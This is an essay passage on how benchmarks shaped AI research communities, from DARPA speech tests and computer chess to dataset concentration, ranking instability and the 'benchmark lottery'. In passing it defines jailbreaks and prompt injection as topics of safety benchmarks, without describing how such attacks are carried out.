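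DARPA had also tried a scored target before. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online chapter, the agency's speech programme of 1971 to 1976 required a system that could handle about 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with fewer than 10% errors of meaning. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the goal in 1976, but no lasting boom in speech research followed, so a numerical goal was evidently not enough. The two programmes differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered, but one may be that a group has nothing left to do once it meets a fixed target, whereas groups ranked on common recordings can keep trying to overtake one another.

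Benchmarks may also have been a result of the field's growth rather than a cause of it. Several people interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered when language processing was so small that everybody knew everybody. Benchmarks spread there in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the community was growing fast, and some interviewees thought people needed them because they could no longer keep track of progress through their friends. Others credited the arrival of methods from machine learning and statistics. Growth may well explain why benchmarks spread, but it can't explain their use in 1987, when nine organisations could still fit in one room.

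The tests themselves probably helped by persuading skeptics. The statistical model was about twenty years old, but many of the people who might have used it didn't take it seriously. Without a shared test, they could have kept dismissing a BBN engineer's claim that it worked better by saying he had picked recordings that suited it. That objection was much harder to make after 1988, because they had run their own programs in the same competition and lost.

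## How a shared test forms a research community

The speech contests gave rival laboratories something in common while they still disagreed about language. Writers who say benchmarks consolidate a community usually have cases like this in mind, but "consolidate" covers several effects. A benchmark can let strangers compare results, let newcomers join without an apprenticeship, give members something to argue about, and mark who belongs. It can have any of these effects without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

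### Four effects

Comparison between strangers matters most when few people can judge a piece of work directly. In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, the sociologist Bernard Koch guesses that for some tasks perhaps five graduate students can evaluate a new paper and its code in detail, while everyone else can look at the score. If a benchmark makes such comparison possible, methods should spread faster after it appears, even to laboratories with no personal ties to the inventors. The quick spread of ideas that Raj Reddy remembered in speech recognition doesn't settle this, because those groups knew each other from regular workshops.

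Scores are comparable only if people run the test the same way. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 benchmarks for the safety of language models, covering made-up facts, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification. Two groups that repair the code differently may report scores under the same benchmark's name after running different tests.

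In Kuhn's account, students join a science by working through solved problems, usually under a teacher. A benchmark offers newcomers a shortcut, because anyone who can download the data can get a score that established researchers recognise. For this reason, Sim expected in her grant abstract that benchmarks would help "geographically under-represented groups" take part in leading research. A rise in first papers by people who have no supervisor or coauthor in the field would be evidence of this effect. A rise in the total number of researchers wouldn't be enough, because a fashionable field attracts both newcomers and benchmarks.

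Members of a community also need something to argue about. Machine learning researchers came to feel that MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was too easy and overused, so some of them made a replacement called Fashion-MNIST, with pictures of clothes. Complaints like these are evidence of a community if they come from several laboratories and people respond to one another. Papers that criticise the same benchmark but ignore each other would suggest only that separate researchers use the same dataset.

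The effect on belonging is the hardest to isolate, because a researcher may report a score on the standard benchmark either to inform her readers or to reassure them. Koch describes how a researcher may know of a dataset that suits her problem better but still use the famous one to make her paper look legitimate. To separate the two motives, editors could send reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in which of these datasets they use, and ask how sound the work is.

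*Benchmark of Benchmarks* offers weaker evidence. Researchers were more likely to use a safety benchmark if its authors were prominent and if its code ran, but they were no more likely to use it if the code met higher quality standards. The link with running code fits the newcomer effect. The link with prominence seems to reflect status, but it is only a correlation, and prominent researchers may also pick more important problems.

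Companies may feel the same pressure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects some of the benchmarks it audits from the reports that developers publish with new models. It keeps those cited in at least two reports, reasoning that developers who independently chose the same benchmark must regard it as serious evidence of capability. But these choices may not be independent, because developers read one another's reports. A company that leaves out a test its rivals all report invites suspicion that it did badly, so it may report the test even if it considers it uninformative.

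A benchmark that everyone is expected to use can make a field less open. A student at a small university can enter the field through a public benchmark, but reviewers who expect results on it can reject her paper if she can't afford the computing power for a competitive score.

### Built together or downloaded

Sim lists five benefits of benchmarking: stronger consensus on research goals, more collaboration between laboratories, more rigorous validation, quicker spread of promising approaches and faster technical progress. She attributes all five to the process itself, partly because people who concentrate on a technical evaluation come to understand what they are evaluating, and their own assumptions about it, in a new way. For example, two researchers who have to agree on whether to count a function call that never runs may discover that they have meant different things by "call" for years.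 Someone who only downloads the finished test adopts their decision without taking part in that discussion.

If Sim is right, a benchmark that one team publishes and everyone else downloads will only partly form a research community. Strangers can compare scores and newcomers can enter the field, but the users haven't learned what their colleagues think the field is for. By her definition, it isn't a benchmark until its users accept it.

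Her own hopes for under-represented groups don't fit the process claim very well. She hoped these groups would benefit because they could download a benchmark from a website and complete it in reasonable time. That benefit comes from the finished product. The process claim is more plausible for consensus and collaboration than for comparison and entry.

Sim's claim also fits machine learning poorly. David Aha's UCI repository and ImageNet both became standards without anyone first gathering the field to negotiate their contents. ImageNet's users argued about it, but mostly after publication. A weaker version of the claim still holds, that people have to argue about a test at some point but can do so after they have started using it.

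At the other extreme, several hundred people contributed to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, mapped a network of benchmarks, authors and institutions. BIG-bench had direct links to 18.8% of the network, and the next most connected benchmark to 2.9%. A link means only that somebody's name is on the paper, and people can submit a task online without talking to the other contributors, so these figures do not establish that Sim's process occurred on a larger scale. A better test would be whether the contributors worked together more in later years than similar researchers who had only downloaded the tasks.

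### Explanations without a paradigm

Sim used Kuhn to explain why a shared test brings people together. Sociologists and philosophers of science explain cooperation among researchers in other ways, which lead to different predictions about benchmarks.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence for his ideas about evolution, its patron wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and local trappers wanted to be paid. They cooperated through objects such as specimens and standard forms for field notes, which each group could use for its own ends. Star and Griesemer called these *boundary objects*, meaning objects flexible enough to suit several groups and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

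MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, is a plausible example of a test that different groups can share without agreeing on what it measures. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that chief executives of technology companies recite their MMLU scores to shareholders. An engineer at one of these companies may use MMLU to check whether a change in training helped, and an official may treat it as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. All three are referring to the same questions and the same percentage.

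In Kuhn's account, people who work on the same puzzles also share commitments, and rival schools fade once a community has a paradigm. Star and Griesemer would expect the groups to keep differing as long as the arrangement suits them. Schools within a field are a fairer test of this than MMLU's shareholders, whom nobody expected to become researchers. Speech researchers converged on one method, as Kuhn would expect, but machine learning researchers long stayed divided despite their shared datasets.

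In *Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Joan Fujimura asked how scientists choose what to work on. She argued that a problem is *doable* when three levels of work fit together: the tasks in the experiment, the laboratory's staff and equipment, and the wider world of colleagues and funders. A profound question is not doable without an affordable experiment, and neither is an easy experiment that no funder cares about.

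CIFAR-10 let many people work on image recognition. It consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Networks could train on it quickly, students could use it on modest equipment, and reviewers knew what a good score was. Hardt calls it the model builder's "swiss army knife", because researchers tried out designs on CIFAR-10 and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. Papers With Code, a website that catalogues machine learning papers with their datasets and results, lists more than 15,000 papers that used it.

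Kuhn explains why scientists change problems mainly by what they have learned or failed to solve. On Fujimura's account, they may also change problems because processors have become cheaper or a funder has lost interest. She would therefore expect small laboratories to leave a benchmark when the cost of competing rises, even if its puzzles are still good.

Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli (2016) proposed *repertoires* as an alternative to paradigms. A repertoire is a combination of skills, materials, institutions and habits that a group can reuse from one project to the next. Their main cases were communities of biologists who study one organism, such as a small weed or worm, and share stocks, databases and rules for exchanging results. Members may hold different theories and still form a lasting community.

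TREC's repertoire for testing search engines included document collections, a method of pooling results, trained assessors, public money and an annual meeting. Around 2000, organisers in Europe and Japan set up CLEF and NTCIR, conferences that used much the same arrangement for other languages. TREC continued with new tasks after its ad hoc retrieval task ended in 1999. Ankeny and Leonelli would expect this, because a group that keeps its equipment and habits can survive the loss of a particular test.

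Kuhn could reply that the search researchers kept their paradigm too, so TREC fits both accounts. Computer vision after 2012 is a slightly better test of them. Kuhn expected many scientists to resist a revolution, some for life. Most vision researchers adopted deep learning within two years, and they kept the same conferences and contest. On Ankeny and Leonelli's account, the change was easier because so much of the repertoire stayed in place. But the change may not have been a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

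Randall Collins (1994) argued in *Why the Social Sciences Won't Become High-Consensus, Rapid-Discovery Science* that technology is the main factor in creating a *rapid-discovery science*, in which researchers agree on older results and move quickly to new ones. Collins thought they agree because disputing an old result is a poor use of time when the next discovery is close. They are confident it is close because they can keep modifying their instruments to produce new effects. Kuhn attributes Franklin's success to Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, while Collins would attribute it to the jar itself and the other electrical devices that experimenters kept improving.

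In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues apply Collins's phrase to machine learning but give benchmarks more of the credit. They argue that the field's complete commitment to benchmarking let it rely less on slower ways of judging work, such as peer review and fitting results into a theory. On ImageNet, for example, researchers could copy the latest winning network, alter it, and see within weeks whether the error rate had fallen and the change was worth keeping. The networks and graphics processors were the modifiable instruments that Collins had in mind.

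These two explanations lead to different expectations for a field that has a shared test but no such instruments. The Fragile Families Challenge was such a case, and its poor predictions are consistent with Collins's view. But one contest is weak evidence, and the speech tests took several years to have their full effect.

### How researchers share datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how machine learning researchers use shared data. In June 2021 they downloaded the whole catalogue of Papers With Code, which Facebook's AI researchers had created and anyone could add to. It listed 4,384 datasets, and they collected 60,647 papers that used them. The site also labels papers by task, such as face recognition or machine translation, and they treated the papers on each task as the work of a *task community*. After cleaning the data, they had 133 tasks and used 26,691 papers to analyze concentration.

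They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if people use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For n datasets, where xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i and x̄ is the average number of uses, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n/(n − 1), because the plain version comes out too low for small n.

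Suppose a task has four datasets, which researchers have used 12, 5, 2 and 1 times. The pairwise differences are 7, 10, 11, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 36. The formula counts each pair twice, so the total is 72. The average number of uses is 5, so G = 72/(2 × 16 × 5) = 0.45. Multiplying by 4/3, the correction for four datasets, gives 0.60.

That was also the median for the real tasks in 2020. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank figures for income inequality equivalent to about 0.25 in Slovenia and 0.63 in South Africa. In a statistical model that adjusted for each task's size and age, the estimated rise between 2015 and 2020 was 0.113. The estimated change was smaller in language processing, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on the details of the model.

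Koch and colleagues describe the trend as concentration on fewer and fewer datasets, but the Gini coefficient can also rise when little-used datasets are added. If someone adds a fifth dataset to the example and one paper uses it, the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.62, although use of the original four hasn't changed. Part of the trend could therefore come from a growing number of datasets that hardly anyone uses. This is less of a worry because Koch and colleagues report that the trend largely held up when they replaced the Gini coefficient with other measures.

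Researchers also use datasets made for other tasks. ImageNet began as a test for recognising and locating objects, and researchers now use it for programs that generate pictures. In the median task community, 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been created for that task, but 57.8% of the uses were of datasets created for other tasks. Image generation was an extreme case, in which only 7.49% of papers evaluated their programs on data designed for that purpose.

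Borrowing datasets from other tasks doesn't fit well with the idea that each community forms around its own test. Two groups working on different problems may share a dataset because both need a famous name on their results. Borrowing is easier to explain by how it helps researchers belong to a community, or by the cost of collecting data, than by a paradigm specific to one task.

Language researchers relied less on borrowed datasets. In their median task, these accounted for only 27.4% of uses, and 76.0% of the datasets were created for the task. Koch and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that these communities may be more coherent because they are larger, or that text may be easier to collect and label than images.

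Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Twelve of roughly 400 institutions accounted for more than half of all 43,140 dataset uses in this part of the study, so their choices can narrow what other researchers work on. Most of the twelve were Western universities and companies. Koch says in the interview that such institutions usually owed their position to one or two very popular datasets.

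The study measures shared habits better than it measures community. Its task communities are sets of papers with the same label, written by people who may never have met or read each other's work. Kuhn advised identifying the community first, which could be done here by checking whether researchers who use the same dataset cite each other more than researchers who work on the same problem with different data do.

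### Later measurements

Cebrian and colleagues extended the question to language models, using data up to mid-2025. They scored 134 public benchmarks for influence, based mostly on citations and partly on how many developers had bookmarked each benchmark's code. They then divided each score among the authors' institutions. They conclude that influence over benchmarks is more concentrated than the production of models. The top institution had about 31% of the influence, while the most productive developer had made about 17% of the models.

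Their exact figures are hard to rely on. They give a Gini coefficient of 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in a table, and a chart shows 0.889 for inequality between countries. They report an index that adds up the squares of the institutions' shares as 0.042 in one place and 0.020 in another, but a single share of 31% would make it at least 0.096. They also asked a language model to supply the authors' affiliations. It seems safe to say that influence was unequal, but not how unequal. They found no statistically clear trend over time, so it is unclear whether the rise that Koch and colleagues saw before 2020 continued.

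*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, gives a different impression. Its largest source, a set of results from the company Artificial Analysis, makes up only 3.53% of the evaluation runs. The next six are tests with between 4,574 and 4,662 runs each. Together they made up a leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, so one organisation's choice probably accounts for about 12% of the repository. However, these figures count runs, and an organisation can run a test thousands of times for a leaderboard without anyone arguing about the results.

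Smaller fields also reuse data heavily. In neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system, *LAND* (2026) counts about 14 datasets cited in a year for each new one released.

### Is a shared ranking enough?

If thousands of people rely on the same few datasets, it matters what they can learn from them. Models' rankings on ImageNet held up on other pictures much better than their scores did, and Hardt argues from such results that the ranking of models is a benchmark's main scientific product. Even CIFAR-10, with its tiny pictures, puts popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet. So does ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size.

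People who disagree about what a test shows can still use it together. One researcher may think that 85% on ImageNet shows real understanding of pictures, and another may think it doesn't. If the better of two networks on ImageNet is also better on other tasks, both researchers can adopt that network without first settling their disagreement.

Hardt doubts that language model benchmarks have the same stability, because developers train these models on huge collections of internet text and outsiders don't know how much of it resembled the test. A weaker model may rank first because more of its training text was similar to the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

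The other reason is that many benchmarks now combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking, which raises the same problems as combining votes in an election. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's places across five tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on the other two, so A leads with 7 points to B's 8. Then a weak model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks A won, and finishes between B and A on the other two. A now has 9 points and B still has 8, so B leads, although neither model has changed and C is last overall with 13 points. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks in this way, and that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

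A community that depends only on a ranking has a problem once that ranking becomes unstable. Developers can choose a combination of tasks that puts their own systems first, and those who rank lower can blame the scoring formula.

Even a stable ranking probably isn't enough to form a research community. Investors can follow the order of models on MMLU for years without joining one, because they never have to explain a result or learn how anyone obtained it. The teams at the xfig workshop had no ranking, yet they ended the day helping each other. Researchers can use a ranking to decide whose work to look at, but whether they form a community depends on what they do next, such as publishing their code, meeting to discuss failures and training students in each other's methods.

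### Divided by methods of testing

Researchers can also divide into groups according to how they test. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them by goals, methods and research cultures into six groups, which they call paradigms. They use the word more loosely than Kuhn did, to mean studies with similar aims, methods and assumptions, so "evaluation cultures" is a better name here.

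| Evaluation culture | What its members usually want to know | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system performs best on standard tasks | 72 |
| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour is true | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability a system has | 15 |
| Evals | Whether a system can do harm, especially at its worst | 13 |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Whether a system stays within guaranteed limits | 10 |
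| Real-world impact | What happens when people use a system | 4 |

The differences matter because the same result can be good news in one culture and bad news in another. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000. Someone from the benchmarking culture records a score of 99.9%, while someone from the evals culture, where people often attack a system to see what they can make it do, records a successful attack. A better average wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they want to make different comparisons and so lack what Sim calls a common motivating comparison.

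People who use the same words may not notice that they disagree. Burden and colleagues give the example of "capability evaluations". Developers and regulators use these to help decide whether a system is safe to release, while a prospective buyer uses them to find out whether the system can automate a job. The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses.

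Burden and colleagues say that these groups often work in isolation and overlook each other's contributions. Their survey supports this only indirectly. They sought out papers that differed from one another, so the counts don't show how common each culture is. They also drew their map of the field from the same features they used to describe the groups, so similar papers were likely to end up close together. Counting citations between the groups would test the claim more directly.

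The number of papers that combine approaches is more informative. The counts in the table add up to 132, but Burden and colleagues' percentages imply about 126 papers, so only about six can belong to more than one culture. One of these had language models write a large collection of test questions about their own behaviour, which served both as a standard benchmark and as a search for safety problems. Another, CogBench, used psychology experiments both to measure language models' traits and to test whether training on human feedback makes models behave more like people.

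## How benchmarks limit the questions a field asks

Every research community leaves some questions alone. Kuhn observed that a paradigm can "insulate" the people who share it even from socially important problems that they can't state as puzzles. He also wrote that scientists justify turning down problems by calling them metaphysical, assigning them to another discipline, or deciding that they are too difficult to be worth the time. Some of these problems had been respectable a generation earlier.

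The argument that benchmarks also shut out questions depends on careers more than on concepts:

1. A benchmark rewards results that its performance measure can score.
2. It offers nothing for results that the measure can't score.
3. Researchers go where the rewards are, because they need publications, grants and jobs.
4. Questions that no benchmark covers therefore lose researchers.

The premises are plausible, but they support the conclusion only where most rewards depend on benchmark results, which was not the case in the late 1980s. Pat Langley, the first editor of machine learning's first journal, asked for papers that evaluated programs theoretically or psychologically as well as by experiment, so a researcher could build a reputation without the best score. Koch and Peterson write that state-of-the-art results later became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major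 venues. After that, a researcher with a question no benchmark measured had to publish elsewhere or attach the question to a paper that also reported a state-of-the-art result.

A question can drop out of a field in several ways. Researchers may never ask it, because it doesn't come up in their daily work. They may redefine it to fit a measure, as when "Does this program understand the text?" becomes "How many of these reading questions does it get right?" Or they may postpone it until they have better tools.

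Postponing a question is often sensible, but the delay can be long. Eighteenth-century chemists wanted to know why metals are so alike, and many thought it was because all metals contain an ingredient called phlogiston. Lavoisier's new chemistry left out phlogiston and didn't explain the similarity. According to Kuhn, nineteenth-century chemists stopped treating the lack of an explanation as a flaw in a theory, and the question returned in the twentieth century.

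The evidence for each effect is different. If researchers have only postponed a question, we can expect them to return to it. If they have redefined it, what they measure should differ from what they say they study. If their community never asked the question, it left no record there, so the best evidence is a neighbouring community that did ask it.

### What chess taught AI to study

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was using to play chess by correspondence. He said chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence, apparently meaning it could do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics. The physicists at his institute kept complaining about the computer time, and he eventually lost his job as director.

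Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, extends Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly. Geneticists who adopted the fly learned a great deal about how parents pass on traits, but they neglected embryology, the study of how an egg becomes an animal. Ensmenger argues that chess influenced AI research in much the same way.

Chess already had the parts of a benchmark when AI researchers took it up. The rules determined who won, the Elo system turned wins and losses into a rating, and players had recorded an enormous number of games in a standard notation, which programmers could use as tests. Go and checkers had clear rules too, but chess had far more prestige in Europe and America. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, pointed out that people generally think chess requires thought. He argued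 that if a machine could play it, we would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow our idea of thinking.

A full chess game can unfold in more than 10¹³² ways, so no computer can examine them all. Shannon suggested two shortcuts. A "Type A" program considers moves more or less indiscriminately but looks only a few turns ahead. A "Type B" program picks out a few promising moves, as a strong human player does, and concentrates on those. Shannon preferred Type B because it seemed closer to real thought, but he described only a Type A program in detail.

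His method is called minimax. The program scores each position where its search stops, with positive numbers for positions that favour White. A common scheme counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program then works backwards. If q stands for any position one move after p, the value V of position p is

V(p) = max V(q) if it is White's turn, or min V(q) if it is Black's turn

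Suppose a chess program playing White can either take a pawn with the queen or make a quiet rook move. If it takes the pawn and Black takes the queen, White ends up 8 points down, while any other reply leaves White 1 point up. Black will take the queen, so the capture is worth −8. The rook move is worth 0 because it leaves the two sides level whatever Black does, so the program moves the rook. A program that stopped counting right after the capture would have taken the pawn and lost its queen. Programmers call this error the *horizon effect*. One remedy is to search further ahead, which a faster computer can do without any new ideas about chess.

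Minimax needed so little memory that Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes in 1976. Each new generation of hardware also made the programs measurably stronger, which was valuable in a field where researchers had trouble delivering other results they had promised. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the Association for Computing Machinery's championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examining 200 million positions per second.

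By the time Deep Blue won, researchers had changed the question they were asking. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, as part of an attempt to simulate human thought. But studies of human players indicated that they rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. Deep Blue played differently, so its victory revealed very little about how people think. John McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding racing flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

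Research on how people play chess continued, but largely in psychology. Simon himself worked on it there, and he called chess AI's drosophila in a 1973 article with William Chase on human chess skill. Kuhn described a similar pattern, in which scientists hand a problem to another discipline.

The Type B approach looks more like a postponed question. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that the best Go programs were still no better than advanced amateurs, because Go has too many possible moves for minimax, and that some researchers hoped work on Go would contribute more to AI than work on chess had. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol using neural networks that had learned which moves were worth examining. Its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat Stockfish, a leading program of the older kind, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions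 per second. This selectivity resembles the Type B approach Shannon described. But nobody could have run such networks on the computers of 1975, so tournaments can explain only part of the delay.

Ensmenger also claims that deep searching came to dominate AI research as a whole, but his evidence for this is weaker. He shows that minimax came to dominate computer chess and that chess was AI's most famous problem, but he doesn't measure what share of AI researchers worked on it. The expert systems of the 1980s, for example, drew little on minimax.

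### Counting papers after 2012

Koch and Peterson describe AI after 2012 as a *monoculture*, a term from farming, where planting a single crop can bring huge harvests at the expense of variety. They searched about 90,000 papers, published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading venues, for keywords related to five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical method called LiteRate to estimate how many papers on each approach appeared over time and when the rate changed significantly.

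Research on deep learning began growing rapidly in 2013, while research on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson count this as a decline because the field as a whole was growing exponentially. If a field publishes 100 papers on support vector machines out of 1,000 one year and 100 out of 4,000 a few years later, their share falls from 10% to 2.5%. Support vector machines would lose much of their prominence even if nobody stopped working on them. Newcomers may have chosen deep learning instead, which would be a milder form of crowding out than premise 4 suggests.

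Some of the other work may also have been published outside the 14 venues searched. Most of those venues are conferences on machine learning, vision, language or web search, where benchmarks matter a lot. A statistician with a new result on Bayesian models might send it to a statistics journal, and the search would miss it.

The counts also track methods rather than the questions researchers ask. A field can put the same method to many new uses, as deep learning researchers did when they took up image generation and much else. Testing whether questions were disappearing would require classifying papers by research question. Koch and Peterson's best evidence on this comes from how machine learning researchers reported results. Tables that gave only accuracy largely replaced the learning curves of the 1990s, which had also shown how much data a program needed. How to learn from few examples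 was still a good question, but standard results tables no longer prompted researchers to ask it.

Publication rates can't establish what caused the change either. Benchmarks had been spreading since 1987, and the field stayed varied for 25 years, so they evidently weren't enough to produce a monoculture by themselves. By around 2012, researchers had also learned to train networks on graphics processors, large collections of labelled pictures had become available, and technology companies had begun to pay for research on a scale that governments didn't match. Researchers might also have moved to deep learning simply because it worked better. A rise in 2013 is consistent with all these explanations. It would be more useful to compare areas of AI that had equal access to processors and data but relied on benchmarks to different degrees. If benchmarks contributed, the areas that relied on them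 most should have narrowed most.

Koch and Peterson's interviews add a reason to think benchmarks did play a part. When a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the system that holds the record. Companies had a similar incentive. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

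A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, presents benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis" in which each strengthened the other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled. Because those networks were so opaque, reviewers had trouble judging them in any other way, and the field relied on benchmarks even more. This account explains the timing better than the claim that benchmarks alone narrowed the field, because the feedback loop needed a method that was both very accurate and hard to understand. It also implies that reliance on benchmarks should have grown fastest where models became hardest to interpret, which counts of papers by method can't test.

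Some deep learning researchers saw the loss of other standards as a gain. In a 2017 speech accepting a prize for an older paper, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that sticking with weaker methods because you have a theory for them is like looking for your car keys under the street light. People usually apply that analogy to benchmarks. LeCun was right that demanding theory also excludes questions, so a fair assessment compares benchmarks with other standards.

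### How the choice of tasks favours some models

Even within the questions a benchmark covers, the choice of tasks can determine which models look promising. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method needs luck as well as quality, because it must suit the tasks the field happens to have adopted.

"The Benchmark Lottery" shows that the ranking of models can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. It recalculates the average scores of about 55 models on different selections of tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and six different models came first in at least one of them. Nearly 60 of the 70 selections disagreed on the order of the top three. On another benchmark, the Long Range Arena, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks the paper lists separately,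 so a researcher who needed only one of those abilities would have done better with another model.

Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the Transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. A small change in the tasks can easily reorder models this similar. The result shows that the choice of tasks can determine which of several similar models ranks highest, but it is weaker evidence that the choice determines which family of models does.

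Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have developed convolutional networks for language instead of Transformers if GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, had used other, equally reasonable tasks. By their count, seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, for example to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A Transformer has an advantage on such tasks because it can take in both texts together and relate each word in one to every word in the other. Processing texts together is often impractical at scale. A search engine with a million documents would have to run the network a million times for each query, whereas a model that summarises each document separately can do most of the computation in advance.

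The suggestion is hard to test, and the Transformer's later record is some evidence against it. Transformers also came to dominate translation and text generation, which are unrelated to GLUE's format. GLUE may have sped up their adoption, but they would probably have become dominant without it.

The lottery metaphor better fits how reviewers behave. Reviewers often complain that a method hasn't been tested on some well-known dataset, whether or not the dataset suits the method. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE. Anyone with an unusual idea had to compete on GLUE against models that other people had spent years tuning.

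### The exaptation tax

An idea that loses on today's tests may be useful for something else. Biologists call the reuse of a trait for a new purpose *exaptation*. Bones that formed part of the jaw in the ancestors of mammals now carry sound through the middle ear. They could take on this role only because they had survived as part of the jaw.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) apply this to research. They argue that an idea has to survive years of looking uncompetitive, and that benchmark culture makes this harder. They call this effect an "exaptation tax". It affects work whose value is indirect or will appear only when people face a different problem, and they think it will matter most for questions such as safety, where nobody has agreed on what success is.

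Lotfi and colleagues describe an advantage that established methods have over new ones. An established method comes with tuned settings, training recipes and software that many people have improved over the years. Someone who proposes a different method must rebuild much of this to make a fair comparison. Machine translation is their clearest example. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods led the benchmarks until about 2014, when better data, processors and training techniques made neural systems competitive. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation but complain that it took so long, although slow computers explain at least some of the delay here too.

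Their other examples vary in how well they support the argument. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. He wasn't working on AI, so he couldn't have aimed at an AI benchmark. His case shows that useful ideas come from unexpected places, but not that benchmarks suppress them. U-Net, a network for outlining cells in medical images, is a real case of exaptation because it later became the basis of many image generators. But its inventors made their name partly by winning a cell-tracking competition in 2015, so a benchmark helped it become established. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures, did not claim to beat existing methods. The conference accepted it even though one reviewer doubted that it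 was strong enough.

Benchmark culture has been enormously successful, which is the obvious objection to criticism of it. It produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as well as GPT-4 and the image generators. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks have "harvested more than [they have] planted". Benchmarks could select neural networks only because some researchers had kept working on them while they were unfashionable. AlexNet, for instance, closely resembled a network that LeCun had built in 1989.

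This is a fair point about credit, but it weakens their own case. Neural networks survived benchmarking from 1987 to 2012, including years when support vector machines often beat them. Their worst period came earlier and involved no benchmark. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that the simplest neural networks could not solve certain problems, and according to Koch and Peterson it left the approach dead until the 1980s. Influential colleagues can evidently drive out an idea as thoroughly as a leaderboard can, so an exaptation tax has to mean that benchmarks drive out more good ideas than other ways of judging research do, and nobody has yet compared them.

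A critic can also object that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened. Lotfi and colleagues know about the ideas on their list because every one of them eventually succeeded. They concede that they can't identify which innovations were lost, and compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They add that the narrowing can be observed, citing Klinger and colleagues' study of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stagnated. They acknowledge that computing costs, the structure of the industry and agreement on methods that work may all have contributed.

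The comparison with conservation justifies some caution, but not any particular level of spending. Lotfi and colleagues argue that if they are wrong, the only harm is some inefficiency, but money for ideas that lead nowhere could have paid for something else. Their claim can be tested, though. Bibliometricians use the name "sleeping beauties" for papers that people ignore for years and then suddenly cite. If benchmarks hinder exaptation, areas that rely heavily on them should produce fewer such papers than similar areas that don't, or the papers should go unnoticed for longer.

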